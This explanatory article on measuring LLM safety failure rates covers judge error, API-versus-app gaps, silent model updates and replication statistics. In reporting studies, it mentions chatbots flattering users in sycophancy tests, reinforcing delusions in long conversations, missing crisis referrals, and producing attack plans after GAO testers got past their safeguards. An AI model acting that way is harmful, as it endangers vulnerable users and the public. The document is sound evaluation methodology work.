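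The same uncertainty affects a test against a limit. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert the limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the share of responses flagged, then lower it to allow for uncertainty in both the trials and the calibration set. For a true limit of 1%, the judge in the example should flag fewer than 2.88% of responses. With 10,000 trials and the smallest calibration set in the table, the allowance lowers this cut-off to about 0.6%. Even a model that never fails would be very unlikely to pass, because the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses. With 1,000 safe responses in the calibration set, the cut-off is 2.1%, and the same model would pass only about three-quarters of the time.

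Scoring errors also make it harder to compare models. The judge multiplies the true gap between two models' failure rates by t − w, and its false flags add noise. Telling a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% rate takes about 3,680 prompts per model with perfect scoring, and about 16,500 with this judge. The second figure assumes the judge has the same error rates on both models. If it wrongly flags 2% of one model's safe responses and 4% of the other's, two models that both fail 1% of the time will score about 2.9% and 4.9%, and running more trials won't remove the difference.

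### Two judges on the same replies

Two capable judges can label the same reply differently. In Larsen's data, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each labelled the same 35,005 replies from two of the tested models as refusals, partial answers or full answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them.

Much of that agreement comes from refusals being so common. Two judges that assigned labels at random, each in its own usual proportions, would agree 71% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

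κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62

The judges' kappa was 0.62, usually described as substantial agreement, but they agreed much less on the replies that matter most. At least one judge labelled 3,453 replies as full answers, and both did so for only 1,417 of them, or 41%.

Haiku also gave the more severe label in 81% of the disagreements. On the same replies, Llama labeled 5.6% as full answers and Haiku labeled 8.3%. If partial answers also count as failures, the shares rise to 13.0% and 19.6%. More trials would not close these gaps. Larsen had no human labels, so the data don't show which judge was more accurate, and part of the gap may come from different standards for what counts as a refusal.

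Larsen then kept only the replies that the two judges agreed on, and the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This 9.3-point fall probably overstates the flips that judges caused, for two reasons. Judges disagree most about borderline replies, so the filter removes real changes in the model's behaviour as well as scoring errors. It also leaves some prompts with fewer runs, and so fewer chances to flip.

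But it isn't a strict upper bound, because the filter keeps every mistake that both judges made. Larsen warns against reading the fall as an estimate of judge noise at all. It does show that many flips don't depend on replies the two judges disagreed on.

### Judges checked against human labels

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open safety judges on 100 responses that people had already labelled, half of them as unsafe. They then had another model rewrite the responses as stories, keeping the content. A human annotator gave the rewritten responses the same labels as before, but the judges often didn't. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the judges' error rates, for a model with a true failure rate of 10%.

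| Judge | Missed failures, original → story | False flags, original → story | Reported rate, original | Reported rate, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 20.4% | 26.0% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 20.6% | 14.2% |

The same model could therefore score anywhere from 6.6% to 28.6%. If a model answered in stories, three of the judges would make it look safer, and LLaMA Guard would make it look less safe.

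Each error rate is based on only 50 responses, so WildGuard's 2% miss rate reflects a single missed response, and its true miss rate could be above 10%. The false-flag rates are probably higher than they would be in an ordinary test, where most safe responses are plain refusals that are easy to score. Eiras and colleagues also tried to cause scoring errors by surrounding each response with harmless text, and WildGuard then missed every unsafe response.

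*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a much larger audit. The researchers ran five attack methods on four open models, using 100 harmful requests and, for one method, up to 10,000 tries per request. An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored the responses, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of these (22%) were harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and not harmful. The labellers used a fairly broad definition of harmful, which covered partial compliance and could include incorrect information.

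The researchers then gave four other judges a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. On Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time, and averaging the judges' scores didn't help much.

The audit shows that a judge's accuracy on ordinary examples is a poor guide to its accuracy on responses produced by attacks. It doesn't show that automated judges are no better than chance in general, because it covered only responses that StrongREJECT had already scored as successful attacks. That sample left out the easy refusals that make up most of a normal test. It also left out every successful attack that StrongREJECT missed, so the audit can't show how many there were.

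Lee and colleagues show that the correction formula still works when the calibration set and the test have different shares of failures, as long as t and w are the same in both. But the two audits suggest that t and w change with the model, the attack and the style of the response. A tester therefore needs a calibration set drawn from the test itself, and can't safely rely on the error rates in a judge's documentation.

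A tester also can't assume that a judge errs on the side of caution. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable responses. One of them, Fanar, missed five to twenty violations for every false flag, depending on the prompt. Another judge did the opposite. One judge's safety filter made it refuse to score many of the bad responses, and dropping those from the results would make the tested model look safer.

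### False failures over many attempts

Scoring errors change the verdict most when a tester counts a request as failed if any of many attempts fails, because every extra attempt is another chance for a false alarm from the judge. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one follows the same formula as the chance of at least one real failure, with the false-alarm rate per attempt, w, in place of the real failure rate, p.

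Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses. If a model never fails and each request is attempted 50 times, this judge will still count 39.5% of requests as failures. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe responses and each request is attempted 100 times, the figure is 87%. To keep the share of requests wrongly counted as failures below 5% over 100 attempts, the judge could wrongly flag only about one safe response in 2,000.

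Their test of Llama 2, with 50 unmodified requests run 100 times each, shows how much the result can depend on the judge:

| How a response was scored | Requests with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Contains no phrase from a list of refusals | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3 model following written scoring rules | 50% |
| Informal check by a researcher | about 42% |

The refusal-phrase method counts any response that doesn't sound like a refusal as a successful attack, even if it is gibberish. In the researchers' main benchmark, attacks that translate requests into less common languages had a 96% success rate under this method, but 2.7% under the Qwen3 judge. On one model, 31 of 50 final responses only translated the request back into English.

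The Qwen3 figure of 50% may also be wrong. A false-flag rate of 0.7% would produce it over 100 attempts without a single real failure. The informal check makes that unlikely, because it found a real failure for about 42% of the requests. But the check relied on one person's judgement, and nobody has measured the Qwen3 judge's error rates on this task.

Which of these methods is more lenient also depends on the attack. The trained classifier counted more successes than Qwen3 on the translated requests, but it counted none for an attack based on fictional scenarios, where Qwen3 counted 37%. An average correction for each judge would therefore be wrong for both attacks.

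*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 92% chance that at least one of ten is harmful. This assumes the judge's mistakes are independent, which they often won't be, because a request that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger others.

### What human checking can repair

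In the example with 10,000 trials, people could check all 288 flagged responses and throw out the 198 false alarms. That leaves 90 confirmed failures, a rate of 0.9%, which is close to the true 1%. Checking the flagged responses takes far fewer labels than calibrating the judge well enough to correct its rate. It also keeps false alarms from accumulating over many attempts, except where the checkers make mistakes.

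Checking the judge's flags can't recover the failures it missed. If the true failure rate is 1% and the judge misses half of the failures, checking every flag would give a rate of 0.5%. With ShieldGemma's 70% miss rate on stories, it would give 0.3%. A rate based only on checked flags therefore underestimates the true rate, and using it to call a model robust is risky.

To find missed failures, people have to check responses that the judge didn't flag, and these are mostly safe. In the example, 10 failures are hidden among 9,712 unflagged responses. Checking 100 of them at random gives about a 10% chance of finding at least one failure, and a 95% chance requires checking about 2,500. If people check 300 and find no failures, up to 1% of the unflagged responses could still be failures. Together with the 0.9% that people confirmed, the failure rate in these trials could be up to about 1.9%.

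A second automated judge is a cheaper check, but two judges can make the same mistake. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were still wrong. The researchers also assembled 41 requests on which judges are more reliable, raising average accuracy to 70%. Scores on this set are more trustworthy, but a test limited to it leaves out requests that are hard to judge.

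### Why testers still use automated judges

Scoring is only one source of error. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, an earlier version of their position paper, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) describe noise at every stage of evaluation, from choosing prompts to scoring replies. Common sets of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use a subset without explaining how they chose it. One attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on between 71% and 85% of requests, depending on the text template around the request, the filtering of the attack's output and the numerical precision of the model. Without a system prompt, it succeeded on 47%.

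They also compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million replies. The judges' results differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and by up to 24% between models, even though all the models in one comparison were variants of the same original. They recommend reporting results from several judges and having people check about 100 examples for every new attack or defence.

Beyer and colleagues criticize automated judges but also give several arguments for continuing to use them. Paying people to label results on this scale is too expensive. Language is ambiguous, so no set of rules will cover every case, and a fully objective measure may be the wrong goal. Researchers also keep improving the judges and making definitions of harm more precise. Beyer and colleagues call these evaluations "the only practical and scalable approach available", despite their flaws. They add that image generation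 advanced quickly even though its standard metrics often disagreed with human perception.

The cost argument is hard to dispute, since nobody is going to read 5.3 million replies. The argument from progress is weaker for safety verdicts. A flawed metric can still help researchers find better methods if it usually ranks them correctly, but a claim that a model fails less than 1% of the time requires an accurate failure rate. Checking 100 examples will reveal a judge that fails completely on a new attack, but it won't show that the judge is accurate enough to support such a claim. If all 100 are safe and the judge flags none of them, its false-flag rate could still be 3%. At that rate, a model that never fails would appear to fail on 95% of requests within 100 attempts.

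## What changes when the test is run in a chat interface

Most of the trials described so far accessed the model through an API (application programming interface), which programmers use, or ran on a copy that the researchers controlled. Ordinary users talk to a model in an app or on a website, where the company adds its own instructions, tools and filters and can change them at any time. The failure rate in the app may therefore differ from the rate measured through the API, and more API trials won't reveal the difference.

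### What stands between the user and the model

When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the app combines it with the company's hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and often with stored information about the user. Routing software may choose which of several models answers. That model may use tools such as web search, and a filter may block or alter the reply before the user sees it. Companies also test new versions on some users and update models without announcing it.

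Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, go through these layers and note which ones an outside tester can control. In short:

| Layer | Can a tester hold it fixed? |
|---|---|
| Memory, chat history, custom instructions | Mostly, by switching them off and opening a new chat |
| Tools such as web search | Yes in ChatGPT and Claude. In Gemini the tester can only ask the model not to search |
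| Hidden instructions | No. Copies circulate online but may be incomplete or out of date |
| Temperature and reasoning effort | No, apart from choosing a mode such as "Instant" or "Thinking" |
| Routing between models | Partly, by selecting a model and keeping the network and subscription the same |
| Trials of new versions on some users | No |
| Model version and silent updates | No |
| Filters on the reply | No |
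| Server load | No |

For the layers in the "no" rows, the tester can record the date, use several accounts, and send the same prompt to the API and the app at the same time. Wang and colleagues did all three, and it was slow. They automatically typed prompts into the chat box instead of pasting them, because one interface turned long pasted text into a file attachment, and they limited themselves to 150 prompts every three hours. At that rate, the 299 trials needed to show a failure rate below 1% take six hours, and the 2,995 needed for 0.1% take 60 hours. A company's terms of service may also forbid automated testing of its app.

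When a company tries out a new version on some accounts, small tests have a particular problem, because every chat on one account may use the same version. Suppose 10% of accounts get a version that fails far more often. A tester with three accounts has a 73% chance of missing that version, however many chats they run on each account. They would need 29 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one that has it. Wang and colleagues had five ChatGPT accounts and three each for Claude and Gemini, which is more than most testers would use.

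Holding a layer fixed also limits what the result covers. A tester who switches off memory gets cleaner trials, but the result applies only to the app without memory, and many users leave memory on.

### The same questions in the app and through the API

Wang and colleagues tested seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. They ran every item from nine benchmarks five times in the chat interface and five times through the API. The software waited until every session was ready before submitting a prompt, so that all systems received it within seconds of each other. The same scoring program graded both sets of replies.

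Scores averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the chat interface, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.6. Test-retest agreement, the chance that two runs of the same item get the same score, was also higher through the API, at 96.9% compared with 94.8% in the interface.

| System | API's lead in score | Agreement, API | Agreement, interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 4.6 points | 96.5% | 90.9% |
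| GPT 5.3 Instant | 2.4 points | 95.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 points | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 4.3 points | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.7 points | 96.7% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6 points | 97.8% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4 points | 98.4% | 97.8% |

These averages include some very large gaps. The largest was on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Each item is a pair of posts about a personal conflict, one from a poster whom readers judged to be in the right and one rewritten so that the poster is in the wrong. A model fails the pair if it sides with the poster both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 72.6% of the pairs through the API but only 44.2% in the app, a difference of 28.4 points. The test had only 100 pairs, but the gap is too big to be explained by the choice of pairs, which would add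 a standard error of only about 7 points even if a model's API and app results on the same pair were unrelated.

Models didn't always do worse in the app. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant did 2.5 points better in the app than through the API, while GPT 5.4 Thinking did 2.0 points worse, which reversed their order. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and app rankings averaged 0.52, where 1 would mean identical rankings. So a tester can't correct API scores by subtracting the same few points from each.

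Of the study's 1,358 items (counting each sycophancy pair as one), 1,058 tested knowledge, mathematics or reasoning, and the other 300 covered social bias and sycophancy. None measured whether a model refuses a dangerous request, and the scoring program dropped refusals from the results. The study is good evidence that an API score can be wrong for the app, but it doesn't estimate the gap for refusals. That gap could be smaller or much larger, because companies may put extra filters around harmful topics.

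### Signs that whole runs differed

Some of the extra inconsistency in the app may come from differences between whole runs. On WinoGrande, a test of working out which person or thing a sentence refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in the app, where agreement between runs was only 77.5%. The 19-point gap had a standard error of 4.9 points over the five runs, but the agreement figures imply a standard error of about 1.4 points if each answer had been drawn independently. Something probably shifted many answers together within a run, perhaps a difference in accounts or routing, although all five runs took place on a single day.

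Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between accounts on the bias test. For GPT 5.3 Instant, three accounts with the same subscription scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8% (p = 0.08). But their test treats the roughly 600 answers from each account as if they came from 600 different questions, when each account answered the same 200 questions three times. Because all three accounts had the same questions, their scores should differ only by run-to-run noise. Given the noise implied by the model's agreement on this benchmark, scores this far apart would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. Wang and colleagues checked four models, which makes the result a little less striking, but it suggests that one account was getting a slightly different product.

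Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 84% on each of the three accounts in this check but 93.1% in the main runs, which used the same 200 questions in the same app. The check does not show what caused the nine-point difference. It could be an update, a different model behind the same name or a mistake in the data.

The paper is also inconsistent about whether the main bias runs were separate trials. According to its methods section, each question was asked in a new chat, but according to an appendix, all 200 were asked in sequence in one conversation. This probably matters little here, because a repeat with a new chat for each question gave almost the same scores (83.1% instead of 84.0% for Haiku, and 93.7% instead of 93.9% for GPT 5.3 Instant). It could matter a lot in a test of harmful requests, because one refusal may lead to another later in the same conversation.

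### What API settings can and can't reproduce

Testers could avoid the slow work in the interface if the right API settings made the model behave as it does in the app. Wang and colleagues first added the app's hidden instructions to the API runs, using copies that circulate online for five of the seven systems. Agreement between API runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%, so hidden instructions may account for much of the app's inconsistency.

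They didn't account for the scores. From the paper's table of 45 model and benchmark pairs, the average gap between API and app works out at 3.8 points without the instructions and 4.2 with them. The paper's text gives 6.5 and 6.4, perhaps because it averages differently, but either way the gap didn't close. The sycophancy results show how unpredictable the effect was:

| Share of sycophancy pairs passed | API | API with the circulated instructions | Chat interface |
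|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 67.6% | 56.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 75.9% | 66.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |

The instructions brought GPT 5.4 Thinking close to its score in the app, but they moved Claude Opus away from its app score and pushed Gemini well past its own. Outside testers have only copies of the instructions, and if those are stale or incomplete, these results may be weak evidence of how the real instructions affect the models.

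Temperature made almost no difference to scores when Wang and colleagues tested four models on two benchmarks, using three temperatures and two values of a related setting that excludes unlikely tokens. No model's score moved by more than 1.6 points on either benchmark, which is small enough to be due to chance. Changing the amount of reasoning had a statistically significant effect in one of eight comparisons, where it moved the score by 2.2 points.

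These experiments used only the bias test and HellaSwag, in which the model chooses the most sensible ending to a passage. They didn't cover sycophancy or WinoGrande, where the gaps were largest, and each setting was run only three times. Sampling or reasoning settings could therefore still explain the largest gaps. The app and the API may also run different models. Companies don't disclose which version the app uses, and Wang and colleagues could only match each app to the closest documented API model.

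### From agreement to verdicts

An agreement of 94.8% sounds reassuring. To see what it implies for a verdict, suppose an item fails with probability p on each run. Two independent runs both fail with probability p² and both pass with probability (1 − p)², so the chance that they agree is

p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

If an item fails with probability p, two independent trials of it disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). The average disagreement rate was 5.2% in the app and 3.1% through the API, so disagreements were about two-thirds more common in the app. If every item had the same failure rate and failures were less common than passes, p would be 2.7% in the app and 1.6% through the API.

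The table shows what a tester who opens five separate chats would see for items with different failure rates:

| Failure rate of the item | Two chats agree | None of five chats fails | At least three of five chats fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 95% | under 0.01% |
| 2.7% | 95% | 87% | 0.02% |
| 10% | 82% | 59% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 68% | 33% | 6% |
| 30% | 58% | 17% | 16% |
| 40% | 52% | 8% | 32% |

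How often a tester mislabels an item after five chats depends on what the label means. If the label describes the item's most common result, the last column gives the error rate, which stays low until the failure rate nears 30%. If the label means that the item fails less than 1% of the time, and the tester applies it after five clean chats, the third column gives the chance of wrongly calling the item robust for every row below the first. For example, an item that fails 2.7% of the time produces 95% agreement, but five chats will still show no failures 87% of the time.

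GPT 5.4 Thinking had 77.5% agreement on WinoGrande, which would correspond to a failure probability (p) of about 13% per chat if failure rates were equal. With a safety test that inconsistent, five chats would all pass about half the time.

Failure rates are unlikely to be equal across items, though, and the average agreement doesn't show how much they vary. The app's 94.8% agreement could also come from 10.4% of items that fail half the time and 89.6% that always give the same result. Five chats would catch at least one failure on 97% of those unstable items. A tester therefore needs the results for each item, because with the same average agreement, five chats can miss most of the items that sometimes fail or almost none of them.

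Agreement also doesn't measure whether the behaviour is good. An item that always fails has perfect agreement. In the app, Claude Haiku's results on the sycophancy pairs agreed 91.4% of the time, even though it failed more than half of the pairs.

### Twenty-turn conversations

Benchmarks with short answers leave out the long personal conversations that have caused much of the concern about chatbots. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested such conversations in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They had the AI model Kimi K2 play a trusting user interested in conspiracy theories, or one showing early signs of mania, in 20-turn conversations. Research assistants copied the messages into ChatGPT by hand, using temporary chats so that nothing carried over. For comparison, a program ran the same scenarios through the API versions that OpenAI offers for evaluating its chat models.

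Two assistants graded every reply for negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and positive ones, such as suggesting professional help. Each instance counted for one to three points depending on its strength. Testing 14 scenarios on two models, with two ways of reaching each model, produced 56 conversations and 1,120 replies.

The number of replies makes the study sound larger than it is. A whole conversation is one trial, so each combination of model and interface had only 14. The intervals below use the published standard errors and treat the conversations as independent:

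| Average points per reply | API | Chat interface | API minus interface (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, negative | 12.7 | 7.4 | 5.3 (1.2 to 9.4) |
| ChatGPT-4o, positive | 0.3 | 2.4 | −2.1 (−3.7 to −0.5) |
| ChatGPT-5, negative | 2.0 | 2.3 | −0.3 (−1.9 to 1.3) |
| ChatGPT-5, positive | 5.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 (−0.3 to 4.0) |

ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, and the difference is large enough to detect even with the small sample. Wang and colleagues' study usually found the opposite. For ChatGPT-5, Kirgis and colleagues report that the app behaved worse, but the difference is smaller and both intervals include zero. A larger test could easily find no difference. Comparing the two interfaces scenario by scenario might narrow the intervals, since both used the same 14 openings.

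The finding that ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the app is also fragile. It compares 0.81 points per reply with 0.02, and when the denominator is that close to zero, one or two more referrals can change the ratio enormously. The comparison between the two models in the app is much more reliable. ChatGPT-4o had about three times as many negative points as ChatGPT-5, a gap of 5.1 with a standard error of 1.4.

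Each scenario ran only once per model and interface, so the study can't separate run-to-run variance from differences between scenarios. The sample is also too small to rule out rare behaviour. Something harmful that appeared in none of the 14 conversations could still appear in up to 19% of conversations like these. The graders didn't agree closely, with a correlation of 0.52 between their totals for each turn, but the main results held whichever grader Kirgis and colleagues used.

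Shorter conversations would have changed the findings. ChatGPT-4o in the app suggested help most often around the fourth turn, then less and less. One assistant noted that the app tried to calm the user for the first five turns and started escalating rapidly after about the seventh. By the last five turns, it was reinforcing delusions and escalating about as much as the API version. A tester who stopped at turn five would have seen the app at its best, and running more five-turn conversations would only have increased the tester's confidence in that result.

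One possible reason for the gap is routing. OpenAI had announced that it might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to another model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no indication that this happens through the API. They couldn't test this explanation, because outsiders can't see which model wrote a reply.

### When the model changes between tests

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their October 2025 results with August 2025 results from Spiral-Bench, the benchmark they had adapted, for the same 14 scenarios. Both sets used the API version gpt-5-chat-latest, with GPT-5 as the judge. This version received about ten times as many negative points as positive ones in August, but more positive than negative points in October.

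With one conversation per scenario, some change between the two dates is inevitable, but chance is unlikely to explain a reversal this large. A difference in how the two teams ran the test is harder to rule out. The best evidence against it is that ChatGPT-4o got roughly the same results in both tests. If the newer setup made models look safer in general, ChatGPT-4o should have looked safer too.

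The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the model. OpenAI describes the model name as pointing to whichever GPT-5 snapshot ChatGPT currently uses. Kirgis and colleagues go too far in concluding that testing for safety and policy purposes is "practically for naught" when the product can change the next day. A result for a dated version stays true of that version, and a test can be repeated. But anyone who reads the August results as a description of "GPT-5" in October will be badly wrong, however many trials were run.

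A company may also update the model during a test. Suppose a tester runs 299 trials over a month without a failure, but the company replaces the model after the first 250. The new version has had only 49 clean trials, so the upper bound on its failure rate is 5.9% instead of 1%. Wang and colleagues found that the hour and the day of the week explained almost none of the variation in their results, but they collected most results for a given model and benchmark within about a week, so their check doesn't rule out changes over months.

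Small tests make it hard to tell an update from chance. If a model's failure rate stays at 10%, there is a 48% chance that, of two sets of five chats, one will be clean and the other will have at least one failure, so the model will seem to have changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 1% to 5%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a tester needs about 222 trials before the update and 222 after. Rerunning the old prompts on the new version helps, but it can't show which layer changed.

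### Two verdicts on consumer apps

In the autumn of 2026, two organisations published alarming results about consumer chatbots. One showed that something could happen, and the other made a claim about how often it happens.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that spring. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), each produced feasible plans for an attack on people or the electricity grid in less than 12 hours. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted at some point, but the testers got around them. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It also notes that the information wasn't new and that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

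GAO tested each platform once, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage. It quotes GAO's Kevin Walsh on "our single test of each of these companies" and reports that GAO described the sample as not statistically significant.

Because GAO checked the plans, its results refute the claim that these apps never help plan an attack. But one failure in one trial gives a lower bound of just 5% on a platform's failure rate. The four tests together give a lower bound of 47% on the platforms' average failure rate, assuming the tests were independent and GAO reported every one it ran. This rate applies to a determined tester who keeps going for hours, so it is closer to the chance of a failure within many attempts than to the chance that a single request gets a harmful answer.

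The result can't be used to rank the platforms either, because all four failed and each faced only one of the two kinds of attack. If one had passed, a single trial would still have left the upper bound on its failure rate at 95%, so its maker would have had no basis for calling it robust.

The second verdict came from Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families. In October, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), from its Youth AI Safety Institute, rated the product an "unacceptable risk". The institute tested ChatGPT in July and early August, before OpenAI launched the teen version, and again after the launch with the same prompts and kinds of accounts. The institute reports more than 4,000 prompts in total, but the assessment's executive summary doesn't divide them by type of harm or give the number of runs per prompt.

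After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the institute considered warranted. Showing that misses are frequent doesn't take a huge sample. Three misses in 12 independent trials would be enough to show a failure rate above 5%, and the institute probably ran many more trials than that. Missed referrals were common under the test conditions, unless the scoring was badly off or the prompts were nearly identical.

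The institute also requires a pass rate of 95% on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. The strength of this result depends on the number of prompts and the size of the shortfall. Suppose each harm had 100 independent prompts. A product that fails 3% of the time would fall short on three or more of the five harms in only 0.5% of assessments. A product that fails 5% of the time, which is the limit, would do so in 29%.

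The finding about parental alerts has a much smaller sample. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. With 13 accounts, the upper bound on the chance of an alert is 21%. The institute did receive alerts for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, and it suspects that alerts depend on an account's history. If so, this safeguard would look broken to any tester who kept trials independent through precautions such as new accounts and empty memory.

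OpenAI disputes the findings, objecting that the testing didn't reflect how the teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026). OpenAI may be right about the alerts if it designed them to respond to a pattern over time. But a teenager in crisis can also have a new account, and the institute's result describes what that teenager's parents can expect. The objection is weaker for the missed referrals, because ChatGPT shouldn't need weeks of history to respond correctly to someone describing a crisis.

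The institute says some protections got worse with the teen version. Even with the same prompts before and after, the comparison can't show that the teen version was the cause, because OpenAI could have changed something else in ChatGPT during the same weeks. Testing adult accounts with the same prompts on both dates would help, since a change that affected every user should also appear in those results.

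## Why small-sample results fail to replicate

Suppose twenty models all fail 20% of the time, and a tester runs each three times. On average, about ten will show no failures, eight will fail once, and two will fail at least twice. A tester who didn't know the true rates would probably call the ten robust and warn people about the two, although all twenty are equally safe.

If the tester runs the same test again, about half of the ten clean models will fail at least once. Each of the two worst models has only a 10% chance of again failing two or more times. The best models will seem worse and the worst ones better, although none of them changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens whenever someone picks out the extreme scorers on a noisy test and tests them again.

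Running more trials reduces the problem slowly. With 100 trials per model, the best and worst of the twenty models would still typically differ by about 15 percentage points, for example 13% and 28%.

Real models do differ, so even three trials give some information, though a bad result can be a much better guide than a clean one. If half of the twenty models fail 10% of the time and half fail 30%, about a third of the models with no failures will come from the worse half, compared with almost nine in ten of those with two or three failures.

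### How selection exaggerates first results

People are more likely to publish a striking result than a dull one. If testers published only when a model failed at least three of five trials, a model that fails 20% of the time would reach that threshold in 5.8% of tests, and the average failure rate in the published tests would be 62%. Repeat tests of the same size would average 20%, and about a third would show no failures.

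This can happen even when nobody cheats, but only in small tests, because a model with a 20% failure rate would practically never fail 60 times in 100 trials.

Selection is even stronger in forum posts. If 1,000 people each open five chats with a model that fails 5% of the time, about 774 will see no failures and about one will see three or more. That person has the most reason to post, and readers never hear about the other chats.

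Selection can also make a model look safer than it is. A developer who tests twenty versions of a model ten times each has a 90% chance of finding at least one version with no failures, even if every version fails 20% of the time. The usual upper bound of 26% after ten clean trials doesn't hold for a version the developer chose because its trials were clean. The developer needs to test the chosen version again and calculate the bound from the new trials only.

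If people repeat only the tests that found a model non-robust, they will correct some false non-robust verdicts but leave the false robust ones in the record.

### Three failures in five, then none

When testers run only a few trials each, they can get very different results from the same model by chance. If one tester sees three failures in five trials and a second repeats the test and sees none in five, the difference doesn't establish that the first report was wrong or that the company has fixed the problem.

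Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the chance of a split this uneven if nothing changed. There were ten trials and three failures. If the failure rate stayed the same throughout, every way of placing the three failures among the ten trials is equally likely, and there are 120 ways. In 10 of them, all three failures fall in the first test. In another 10, all three fall in the second. The two-sided p-value, which counts splits in either direction, is therefore

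p = (10 + 10) / 120 = 0.17

If a model fails three of five trials in one test and none of five in the next, its failure rate could have dropped a lot. It could also have stayed the same, since any rate between about 15% and 52% lies inside the exact 95% intervals of both tests. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they conclude that two rates differ. With five trials in each test, the p-value falls below 0.05 only if the failure counts differ by at least four.

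A correct result can easily fail to replicate. If the first test measured the true difference exactly, and that difference was only just significant, an identical repeat has about a 50% chance of being significant, because it is about equally likely to yield a larger or smaller difference.

Asking whether the second test "confirmed" the first is therefore the wrong question. The tester should ask whether the two failure rates differ, and that takes far more than five trials. The formula for comparing two models also works here, with 1.96 in place of 1.645 because a repeat can come out either higher or lower. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, it gives:

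| First failure rate | Second failure rate | Trials needed in each test |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | about 20 |
| 60% | 30% | about 40 |
| 20% | 10% | about 200 |
| 10% | 5% | about 430 |
| 2% | 1% | about 2,300 |

Fisher's exact test is more cautious than this formula and needs roughly 10% to 25% more trials.

A large replication can't make up for a very small original sample. For example, an original test might find three failures in five trials, while 10,000 new trials show a failure rate of 20%. The two results are still just about compatible, because a model with a 20% failure rate would fail at least three trials in 5.8% of five-trial tests.

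Selective publication makes the comparison less reliable. Suppose the true failure rate is 20% in both tests, and someone publishes the first because it happened to produce three failures in five trials. A second tester then runs 20 trials and compares the two results with Fisher's test. The comparison has a 21% chance of falsely showing a statistically significant drop, though the risk of a false alarm is supposed to be at most 5%. The p-value is valid only if nobody chose the first result for being high.

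The tester can avoid both problems by rerunning the old and new setups with fresh trials and leaving the published result out of the comparison.

### Finding out why a repeat failed

Even a real difference between two tests doesn't mean that the first one was wrong. The second tester may have used a newer version of the model, other prompts or a stricter judge. Each explanation needs its own check:

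| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance | Run the original test again, unchanged, with enough trials to detect the difference |
| A changed model | Run the same prompts on the dated old version and on the current one |
| Different prompts | Run both sets of prompts on the same model on the same day |
| A different judge | Have both judges score the saved replies from both tests |
| A different number of attempts | Recalculate both results for the same number of attempts per request |
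| A different interface | Send the same prompts to the app and the API at the same time |

Two of these checks, swapping judges and recounting attempts, usually need no new trials. If both testers saved every reply, they can do these checks in an afternoon, so it makes sense to start there.

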